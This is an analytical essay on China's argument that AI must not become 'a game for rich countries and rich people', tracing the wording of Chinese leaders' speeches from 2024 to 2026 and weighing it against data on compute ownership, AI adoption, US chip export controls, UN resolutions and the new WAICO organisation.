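# China's argument that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people

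## What Xi said in Rio and how Chinese leaders have repeated it

The inclusion argument is China's claim that the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) should chiefly ensure that developing countries share in the technology's benefits and help make its rules. Its best-known form comes from President Xi Jinping, who told the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 that AI should benefit everyone and not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Xi and other Chinese leaders have since made the same point in other words. The changes in wording matter because "rich countries" covers several dozen states, while some later versions describe almost no country except the United States.

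China counts itself part of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Chinese officials speak of an AI divide, meaning a gap between and within countries in the ability to use, build and govern AI. Part of that gap is in compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. To narrow the divide, China proposes capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions they need to use, build and regulate AI.

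Other terms come from China's technological rivalry with the United States. Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad, and here the term mainly refers to US limits on selling China advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. An open-weight model, the closest AI equivalent of open-source software, is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt it.

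### The speech in Rio

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and includes the largest rich economies as well as big developing ones such as India, Brazil and Indonesia. Its leaders have met since the financial crisis of 2008. They pass no binding rules, so a speech at the summit is mostly a statement of position. The second session in Rio, on 18 November 2024, dealt with reforming the institutions of global governance.

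Xi (2024), *习近平在二十国集团领导人第十九次峰会第二阶段会议关于“全球治理机构改革”议题的讲话(全文)*, is the official bilingual text of Xi's remarks to the G20 session on reforming global governance institutions. It covers the world economy, finance, trade, digital technology and the environment, and discusses AI under digital technology. Xi called for more international governance and cooperation so that AI would be "for good and for all", and "not a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". The rest of the passage lists what China had already done, including hosting the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly government-sponsored event in Shanghai, and its part in a UN resolution on capacity-building. Xi did not say which countries or people he meant, and he did not use the line to demand chips, money or votes.

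Xi made firmer demands elsewhere in the speech. On finance, he asked for more voice and representation for developing countries, through a review of shareholding at the World Bank and a realignment of quotas at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country's votes depend largely on its shares in the World Bank and its quota in the IMF, so both measures would move votes from rich countries to developing ones, including China. On trade, he called for restoring the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system and warned against fragmenting the global market. On the environment, he called on developed countries to give developing ones funding, technology and capacity-building support. The remark about AI applies an older complaint to a new technology. Rich countries hold most of the resources and votes, and China does not want either pattern repeated in AI.

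Xi had spoken about hunger and poverty at the summit's first session on the same day. In that speech, *习近平在二十国集团领导人第十九次峰会第一阶段会议关于“抗击饥饿与贫困”议题的讲话(全文)*, Xi (2024) recalled telling an earlier G20 summit that the world cannot be prosperous and stable while the poor get poorer and the rich get richer. Xi therefore regularly contrasted rich and poor in his G20 speeches before he applied the contrast to AI. He also asked for more bridges of cooperation and fewer "small yards with high fences" (小院高墙). This was a reply to US officials, who had used the image of a small yard and a high fence to describe strict controls on a short list of sensitive technologies.

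Observers at the time noticed both messages. In *Xi Jinping Positions China as a Reliable Partner for the Global South*, an analysis for the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, Ma (2024) treated the two speeches as an appeal to developing countries. Mobile World Live, a trade news site, reported Xi's call to spread AI's benefits beyond the richest nations and added that he "appeared to attack current US trade policies" on advanced technology.

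### The Chinese wording and its forerunners

The published Chinese text is 避免其成为“富国和富人的游戏”, literally "avoid its becoming 'a game of rich countries and rich people'". The official English drops the quotation marks and replaces the verb "avoid" with "not". A Reuters report carried by the Philippine broadcaster DZRH News, *China's Xi tells G20 Summit* (2024), uses "game of rich countries and the wealthy". Both "the wealthy" and "rich people" are accurate translations of 富人.

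The official text uses 避免, "avoid", which implies that cooperation can still prevent AI from becoming a rich countries' game. A version with 不能成为, "must not become", departs from that text and is stronger, because it would turn the remark into a prohibition and imply that somebody is already breaking it.

The quotation marks could mean that the phrase is borrowed, figurative or ironic, since Chinese writers use them for all three. Xi credited nobody. Rio is the earliest documented official use of the line about AI, but the phrase may already have been in circulation. The other half of the sentence is certainly older, since "Governing AI for good and for all" was the theme of WAIC in July 2024, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening address, according to the Shanghai government's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024).

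China did not at first treat the line about the "game" as essential. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 19th G20 Summit* (2024), kept "for good and for all" but left that line out. The ministry probably cut it to shorten a long text rather than out of diplomatic caution, since the summary also omits the UN resolution on AI and the appeal for debt relief, neither of which would have caused much offense.

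The idea behind the line goes back at least to the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for developing and governing AI, which Xi put forward in October 2023. Foreign Minister Wang Yi drew on it at a UN meeting on 25 September 2024, less than eight weeks before Rio. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Wang (2024) called AI "a common asset of humanity" and asked countries not to "erect walls, decouple or discriminate". He wanted a governance mechanism within the UN in which every country takes part with equal rights, opportunities and rules.

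Wang's warning, however, had a different target from Xi's. Wang said AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony or seeking unfair advantages", and "hegemony" is the usual word in Chinese diplomacy for American dominance. Xi's sentence in Rio referred to wealth, not hegemony, which made it easier for a Brazilian or South African listener to agree with it without taking a side between Washington and Beijing.

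### From rich countries to a single country

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, repeated the phrase at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, while answering a question about AI and other innovation after his speech. He said that China shares its scientific achievements with the Global South to keep innovation from becoming "a game reserved for rich countries and rich people", according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025).

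Ding's version still mentions rich countries and rich people, but it is about science and technology in general rather than AI. Xi had used the line in Rio to set a goal for the G20, while Ding used it in Davos to describe China's own conduct, citing its cooperative relationships on science and technology with more than 160 countries and regions. On AI specifically, Ding raised a different danger. If countries fell into disorderly competition, AI would become a "gray rhino", an expression for a large and obvious threat that people neglect. Ding wanted the UN at the centre of the rules to prevent this.

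Li Qiang changed the wording much further at WAIC on 26 July 2025. Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, writes that Li warned AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Bloomberg Tax's *China Premier Warns of AI ‘Monopoly’ as US Effort Quickens* (2025) used "monopoly" in its headline. These are journalists' translations, so a single English adjective such as "exclusive" is weak evidence of Li's wording. The evidence that he replaced "rich" with "few" and "people" with "companies" is stronger, because the reports agree on both changes.

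Both substitutions change the argument. A complaint about "the few" concerns concentrated control of the technology rather than income. Most rich countries build no leading AI models, so the complaint covers wealthy countries that depend on foreign models as well as poor ones. Replacing "rich people" with "companies" drops the subject of inequality within countries, including China, and shifts the focus to the firms that own the most advanced systems.

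Li's version has an awkward side for China. China calls itself a developing country, so by its own description it is not one of "the rich countries". But its large AI industry makes it much harder to exclude from the few countries that might have the game to themselves.

Li named no country, but journalists connected his warning to the United States. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, noted that the Trump administration had released a plan to expand American AI exports to allies only days before, and wrote that Li "appeared to refer to Washington's efforts to stymie China's advances in AI". Chronicle.lu, a news site in Luxembourg, reported the warning alongside US export controls on advanced chips, which Washington justifies by saying the chips could help China's military. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on the timing and the well-known dispute, and Li's words would apply to any group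 of countries that kept AI to itself.

The closest Li is reported to have come to the Rio wording is "exclusive game". He represented China at the next G20 summit, in Johannesburg in November 2025, where he had the same kind of audience that Xi had addressed a year earlier. *Premier makes AI appeal at G20 summit* (2025), from Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK, reports that Li called for the wide application and effective governance of AI, and for development in a direction that is "beneficial, safe and fair". His call for fairness repeats the principle of Xi's Rio line without its accusation against rich countries and rich people.

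When Xi opened WAIC on 17 July 2026, he replaced the image of a game with a musical one. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) said AI development must not turn into "a solo performance by a single country" and called for countries to play together, like an orchestra. The criticism is now aimed at one country instead of a few. Xi again did not name the United States, but it is the only plausible candidate. He made the reference plainer by opposing "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others, since Washington defends its export controls on national security grounds. The new image also removes the difficulty in Li's version, because China does not count itself among the accused when it complains about a single country.

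In the same speech, Xi called for help with capacity-building in the Global South to bridge the AI divide and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". Unlike the earlier versions, this wording implies an older injustice and suggests that those who lost out before have a claim to better treatment this time. Xi did not say what the older injustice was, but had begun the speech by recalling the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Analysts consulted for CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) linked the phrase to a story long told within China about how countries suffer when they fall behind in a technological revolution. On that reading, Xi was referring to China's own history as well as to the current situation of Africa or Latin America.

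The target of the criticism narrows between Rio and Shanghai, but not steadily. Wang attacked hegemony before Rio, and Ding's version in Davos was broader than Xi's. Chinese leaders have drawn throughout on two complaints, about the poverty of some countries and the dominance of one, and have varied the emphasis between them. The July 2026 speech contains strong versions of both.

### The latest speeches, and the same worry elsewhere

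Four months later, on 19 November 2026, Xi spoke in Shenzhen to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 member economies include China and the United States. He called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged the broad application of AI (Xi, 2026, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). The complete Chinese text mentions neither a game nor a solo performance (Xi, 2026, *习近平在亚太经合组织第三十三次领导人非正式会议上的讲话（全文）*). All that remains of the complaint is a request for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation in science and technology. In a speech to business leaders the day before, Xi had likewise asked for deeper cooperation on AI and for development that benefits all economies (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*).

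Xi may have been milder in Shenzhen because China was the host and President Trump was in the city, although he had used the "game" line in Rio when President Biden was at the summit. AI was also a small part of his Shenzhen remarks, which dealt mainly with trade and regional ties. One omission does not show that China has dropped the line.

Other countries share some of the worry behind this argument. The UN resolution on capacity-building that China proposed in 2024 had 143 co-sponsors, by Wang's count. Caixin's *APEC领导人如何看待AI产业发展？* (2026) reported that the leaders of Australia, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam all argued at the APEC business summit that countries need to cooperate across borders to realise AI's economic potential. The Chinese magazine opened the article by saying that cooperation on AI should not stop at the technologically leading countries and companies, and that developing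 countries and smaller firms should share the gains. Even Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whose country is rich and an American ally, said that no economy could obtain the full benefits of AI alone.

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for stronger global coordination and work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to People's Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Xi and Wang also want common rules, with an important role for the UN. But the danger Guterres named was "technology without accountability", which could exist even if a country shared its AI generously with the Global South. Independent oversight would back the proposed framework.

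## The steps of the argument and the evidence for each

Chinese leaders have stated the inclusion argument a sentence or two at a time and have never laid it out step by step. The fullest academic version comes from Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, which a team at Fudan University in Shanghai prepared for WAIC. The following reconstruction draws on the speeches and on Yao:

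1. A few rich countries and their companies hold most of the world's AI capability.
2. Left alone, the gap between them and everyone else will widen and last.
3. Monopoly, export controls and rule-making by small groups of countries are a main cause of the gap.

Governance should therefore put development first, run through the UN and remove barriers to the spread of technology.

A defender could give up part of the third premise and keep the rest. Yao lists weak infrastructure, high costs and poor support for local languages alongside concentration and great-power rivalry, so Yao's version of the premise holds even if export controls matter little. Yao interprets the second premise as the fear that developing countries will keep supplying data, buying products and following other people's rules, and will rarely get to build models or set standards themselves.

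### Who holds the capability

The first premise holds up well for compute, the easiest part of AI capability to measure. The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the leading AI chips, measuring their computing power in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI compute. All Chinese companies together had just over 5% at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

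Those figures leave out the chips that Chinese buyers smuggle in or rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google's quarter share is about 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of around 20 million. The smuggled chips would then add about three percentage points to China's share, and the country would still own less than a tenth of the total. For rented chips, ServerNews, a Russian trade site citing the South China Morning Post, reported that China has access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026.

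The hardware is also located in few countries. Three researchers at the University of Oxford counted the sites where cloud companies rent out AI chips to the public. They found 132 hubs in 33 countries, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. More than 150 countries have virtually no such compute, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. China looks much closer to the United States here than in Epoch AI's ownership figures because the researchers counted every hub equally, regardless of size.

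In an earlier paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, the same team (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) used "Compute North" for countries that host chips suited to training advanced models and "Compute South" for those whose chips are mainly good for running them. They called the remaining countries a "Compute Desert".

A country that hosts a data centre does not necessarily control it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and estimates that US companies operate 48% of them by investment value. The US government can put legal pressure on those companies.

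Model-building is at least as concentrated, but China's position in it is much stronger. Poleg charted Epoch AI's database of notable models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Even then, China would be well ahead of any third country.

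In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's figures by the Chinese news site IT之家. The United States builds most of the leading models but ranked only 21st in use, at 33.0%. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1%, followed by Singapore at 64.3%.

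The divide between countries depends on whether one measures AI use or model-building. Use broadly follows income. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Microsoft's figures, found a strong correlation between use and GDP. In model-building, the divide is between the United States and China and all other countries, rich or poor. Xi's "rich countries" therefore describes the users of AI better than its builders, for whom Li's "few countries and companies" is more accurate.

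China is a leader in AI but is short of chips, as Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia illustrates. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that the campus can hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That probably makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it is only about 7% of the size of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

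To observers in Washington, Horinger looks like evidence that China is behind, but to those in Nairobi or Lima it looks like something only a great power could afford. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capital cost so far at $6.4 billion, while Brazil's national AI plan, by Yao's figures, comes to about $4 billion over four years. China can fairly complain of a shortage relative to the United States, but a country with no AI data centre faces a different kind of shortage.

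### Whether the gap will widen and last

Microsoft's figures seem to confirm the second premise. The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and the last from IT之家. The final column is calculated by division.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
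| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft wrote that adoption in the North was growing more than twice as fast as in the South. That is correct in percentage points for the first quarter of 2026, but the two have grown at similar proportional rates. Between the first and last rows, use rose by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. The gap in percentage points is widening because the North started higher. The data also cover only about a year, and Microsoft derives them from activity on its own software, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access.

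Falling prices are the best evidence against a lasting gap. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At such rates, a district clinic in Malawi may be able to afford a service that only a rich country's hospitals could afford two or three years earlier.

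Open-weight models also help because users can keep running them even if the developer changes its terms. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes their growing popularity, and Yao mentions a Malaysian company that runs an open-weight model on Chinese chips. Even when the download is free, running a model takes chips, electricity and people who know how to maintain it, so a country in the "Compute Desert" usually has to rent capacity elsewhere.

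A defender of the premise can accept all this and point out that prices fall for a fixed level of ability while the best models keep improving, so poorer users may always be a year or two behind even as their own models get better. Whether that matters depends on the task. A farmer who wants advice about a crop disease needs a model that is good enough, and loses nothing if a bank in New York has a better one. But a software exporter competes directly with firms that have the better model, and someone defending a computer network may face attackers who have it.

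The most capable systems are also not always for sale. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability, and asked them to use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. Everyone outside the programme had to wait, however much they could pay. A private company decided who got access, which is close to the "exclusive game" Li had warned of.

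The wait was short, however, as Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. There was also a good reason for the delay, since immediate release would have given criminals the same tools as everyone else. And when a selected organisation repairs a widely used program, people who use it in Lagos benefit too. The case is a good example of dependence, because the countries outside had no part in the decision, but it does little to show hoarding for profit.

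The evidence supports a weaker premise than the original. Poorer countries will probably get much better AI every year, but they will probably remain behind in ownership and model-building and get the newest systems later.

### How the chip controls work and whom they bind

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls through licences. A company must apply for one before sending a listed chip to a listed destination or customer, and BIS can refuse. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement covers sales to any firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the firm itself is located (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026).

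A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains two relevant changes. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This closes a route that had let Chinese firms rent chips abroad that they could not import. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as well as to several groups of countries that were already restricted.

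Washington's security rationale is to keep the chips from strengthening China's military and its most advanced AI, and to stop them from reaching China through other countries. Trade data support the second concern. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this discrepancy consistent with large-scale smuggling.

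The controls affect China most. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei, and finds that the controls restrict Huawei's most important ways of expanding. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026.

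Supporters of the controls regard this as a success. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. It also warns that China could then build data centres around the world that compete with American ones. This concern is as much commercial as military, which gives some support to the Chinese suspicion that the controls protect American business as well as national security. Developing countries looking for a second supplier would welcome the competition.

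### What the controls cost other countries

The November rule makes the third premise more plausible than it was a year ago. Four of the five newly listed countries are developing countries by any ordinary definition. Brazil, where Xi first used the line about rich countries, is the only South American country with a hub in the Oxford count. The rule also exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one can, which pushes Brazil towards the dependence Yao describes.

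SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This cost the data centres' owners money, but it is less clear what local people lost, because some of the data centres would mainly have served Chinese tenants.

The chip controls explain much less in the poorest countries. Kenya and Nigeria are in none of the restricted groups, and neither has a hub in the Oxford count. The United Arab Emirates is in a restricted group, yet it has the highest rate of AI use in the world. If chip controls were the main cause of the divide in use, one would expect lower use in the Emirates and higher use in Kenya and Nigeria.

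Other obstacles match the divide between rich and poor countries more closely. According to Microsoft, 88.9% of people in the Global South have electricity, compared with 98.1% in the North; 65.7% use the internet, compared with 90.1%; and 48.2% have basic digital skills, compared with 70.1%. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. Language matters separately from income. Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, have lower AI adoption even after adjusting for GDP and internet access.

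The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reaches a similar diagnosis and adds weak management and institutions to the list. It advises developing economies to adapt cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local needs and leave frontier models to others. Little of this requires the chips that the United States restricts. Microsoft has an interest in blaming missing infrastructure rather than market power because it sells AI services, which the World Bank does not.

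China's defenders can fairly reply that the controls could also hurt people who rely on free models. Chinese laboratories publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and poorer countries have more reason than most to use them. If the controls slow those laboratories, they also slow the improvement of the free models available in Dhaka or Accra. Nobody has quantified this effect. A delay of up to nine months, Ahmed's figure, would be a real loss for a software firm but a small one for a village without power.

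Monopoly is a partial explanation. Five companies own most of the compute, but four of them rent out some of theirs, so ownership is more concentrated than access. Much of the concentration also comes from the high cost of building, as Horinger's price suggests, and would exist even if no one were trying to exclude others. But high costs do not justify dependence on a supplier whose government may change the rules, as Washington did in November when it extended licensing to rented chips.

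Exclusive rule-making probably explains the least. In its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that took part in none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. Their lack of representation is a fair complaint, but G7 rules did not cause problems such as Malawi's power cuts. The exclusion has also eased somewhat since the report, with the UN holding its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026.

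### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need more support. A wide gap is a reason to spend more on development, but it does not show that safety can wait. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, came close to saying that it can at WAIC in July 2026: "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He thought countries should first be able to seize the technology's opportunities. But fraud and cyberattacks cross borders whether or not the victim's country has an AI industry. Yao is more careful and calls for "equal emphasis" on development and security. Some capacity-building would serve both aims, because a government without engineers cannot inspect an AI system.

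The case for the UN rests more on fairness than on results. Every country has a seat there, which answers the complaint that 118 countries are left out of the main AI governance initiatives outside the UN. But the UN cannot make the United States grant a licence for chip exports, and most of the money for power lines and schools will have to come from national budgets, development banks and investors.

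The case for removing barriers depends on whether the security rationale for them is sound, a question the inclusion argument leaves out. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called the rationale overstretched but did not say where a legitimate restriction would end. China could more easily defend a narrower demand that Washington offer quicker licences to Brazilian or Indonesian operators that accept checks against smuggling. This would reduce the burden on third countries and leave the controls on China in place. China would gain little from it, which may be why its leaders have not proposed it.

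### The missing remedy for "rich people"

In Rio, China warned against AI becoming a game for rich people as well as rich countries, but the remedies it proposes are all arrangements between governments, such as training, infrastructure, a voice at the UN and fewer trade barriers. None of them determines who gains inside a country. For example, a new data centre may serve banks and ministries in the capital and do nothing for farmers.

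Rich countries have access to AI, but its use within them is still uneven. Gibson's (2026) *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* reports that large firms in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, are more than twice as likely to use AI as the average firm. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes a significant divide between urban and rural counties.

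Incomes are also unequal within China, where the National Bureau of Statistics put average disposable income in the cities in 2024 at about 2.3 times that in the countryside. It is harder to tell whether AI use is equally uneven, because Microsoft's estimates are less certain for parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The government's main domestic programme, "AI Plus", aims to spread AI through every industry. That may raise incomes generally, but it is a growth policy, and the owners of the most automated firms could easily gain the most.

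Chinese diplomats could answer that the omission is deliberate. China opposes interference in other countries' internal affairs, and few governments would sign an AI agreement that set rules on how they tax or whom they train. Cheap models also reach some poor people without government help. This is a reasonable defence of leaving redistribution out of a treaty, but it means China offers no policy to support its warning about "rich people". Capacity-building could become such a policy if the partners aimed it at rural schools, clinics and neglected languages, though the argument doesn't require this.

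## What China has done: a UN resolution, training and a new organisation

Since 2024, China has followed up its argument for inclusion with a UN resolution, several cooperation plans, a new international organisation and aid pledges. Only the organisation is based on a treaty. The other measures are voluntary, so their value depends on what China and its partners do with them.

### Resolution 78/311 and its American counterpart

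UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is China's resolution on AI capacity-building. It had more than 140 co-sponsors and covers only civilian AI. Members adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024, according to General Assembly records. Resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, but diplomats value them because they can quote the agreed wording in later negotiations.

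In the resolution, governments agree to bridge the AI divide "between and within countries" and encourage one another to share knowledge, train people and set up joint laboratories. The main responsibility falls on developed countries and "those developing countries in a position to do so", a phrase that lets China act as a donor without calling itself developed.

Much of the wording protects countries that already have the technology. Governments encourage its transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase that lets companies refuse to share a model or a chip design. They also promise to respect intellectual property, and they call for more financing but name no sum, fund or deadline. They asked the Secretary-General to report on developing countries' difficulties with AI "within existing resources", meaning with no extra budget.

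The resolution's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" is the part China can most easily use against US export controls. However, the phrase applies to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the text does not define discrimination. The United States supported the resolution without giving up anything, since it defends its controls on security grounds.

The resolution also comes closer than Xi's speeches to a remedy for the "rich people" half of the Rio line, because it addresses who benefits inside a country. But it only encourages governments, companies and civil society to remove barriers facing people in poverty, people in rural areas, women, Indigenous peoples and people with disabilities.

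Three months earlier, the United States had led a resolution, 78/265, which the Assembly also adopted without a vote. China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. Both texts leave out military AI and call for narrowing the divide. The American resolution focuses more on how governments use AI and calls on them to stop using systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. China's resolution includes several general commitments to human rights but no such request, and it covers training, laboratories and business conditions in more detail. It also reaffirms the American resolution by name. In mid-2024 many governments supported both, which they could do without contradiction.

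### What the UN has set up since

The UN's two new AI bodies grew out of the Pact for the Future, which world leaders agreed in September 2024, rather than out of China's resolution. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, and the other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting open to every member state. The General Assembly set their terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), which excludes military AI, as both 2024 resolutions did.

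The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026. Its members set out to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks without undue optimism or pessimism. Such an assessment could help a government that has few experts and would otherwise have to rely on companies for advice about their own products.

Neither body can make binding rules. Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that governments are not discussing a UN treaty to regulate AI either (2026). The new bodies let developing countries state their views and give them some shared information, which partly addresses China's complaint about who makes the rules. They do not provide compute or training.

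### The Action Plan and the initiatives that followed

China's *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) came out in September 2024, less than three months after the resolution, which it cites as a basis. Its five goals cover infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, literacy and training, data, and safety. The safety goal includes joint risk assessments and common standards developed under the UN, so China was not presenting development as a substitute for safety.

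The plan then lists ten actions. In nine, China or its government "is ready to" do something, such as build joint laboratories, develop language data or share methods of testing AI. The word "will" appears in only two. One commits China to holding short and medium-term training programmes, but doesn't specify how many. The other is the plan's only countable promise, to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

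Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's main economic planning agency, claimed in June 2026 that China had run regular exchanges and training programmes for developing countries. China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026), which reported the remark, gives no number of events or participants, so the scale of the programmes is unclear. Even a full count would reveal little about what the participants learned or whether they used it at home.

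The Action Plan also leaves out the phrase "human rights", which was in the July resolution it builds on. Over 140 governments had put their names to that resolution, while China wrote the plan alone in September. The plan does mention privacy, discrimination and the digital rights of women and children.

Three further steps added more structure than substance:

- In December 2024, China and Zambia convened a group of friends on AI capacity-building at the UN. Such groups are informal caucuses in which diplomats compare notes and prepare common positions. They have no budget and no power over their members.
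- In July 2025, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, a list of 13 aims ranging from digital infrastructure to safety.
- In September 2025, Li Qiang proposed the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative, which extends the approach of China's domestic "AI Plus" programme to work with other countries.

None of these initiatives obliges a partner to do anything, but a small foreign ministry may find it hard to keep track of so many overlapping programmes or to know which to ask for help.

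### Who has joined WAICO

Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed two weeks later, according to CCTV's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The list below follows *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards policy.

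| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
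| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that the membership had reached 38 by 19 August. The 37 countries in the table do not include any European Union member, the United States, Britain, Japan or India. India's absence is the most awkward for China, because India has more people than any other country and speaks for the Global South as often as China does. Thailand is not in the table either, although its prime minister praised WAICO at the opening of WAIC.

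SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half the world's territory and population. China accounts for more than two-fifths of those people. The members make up only about a fifth of UN member states, and only 13 of Africa's 54 states have signed. That is still a respectable start for an organisation a few months old, and members such as Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa also have good relations with Western governments.

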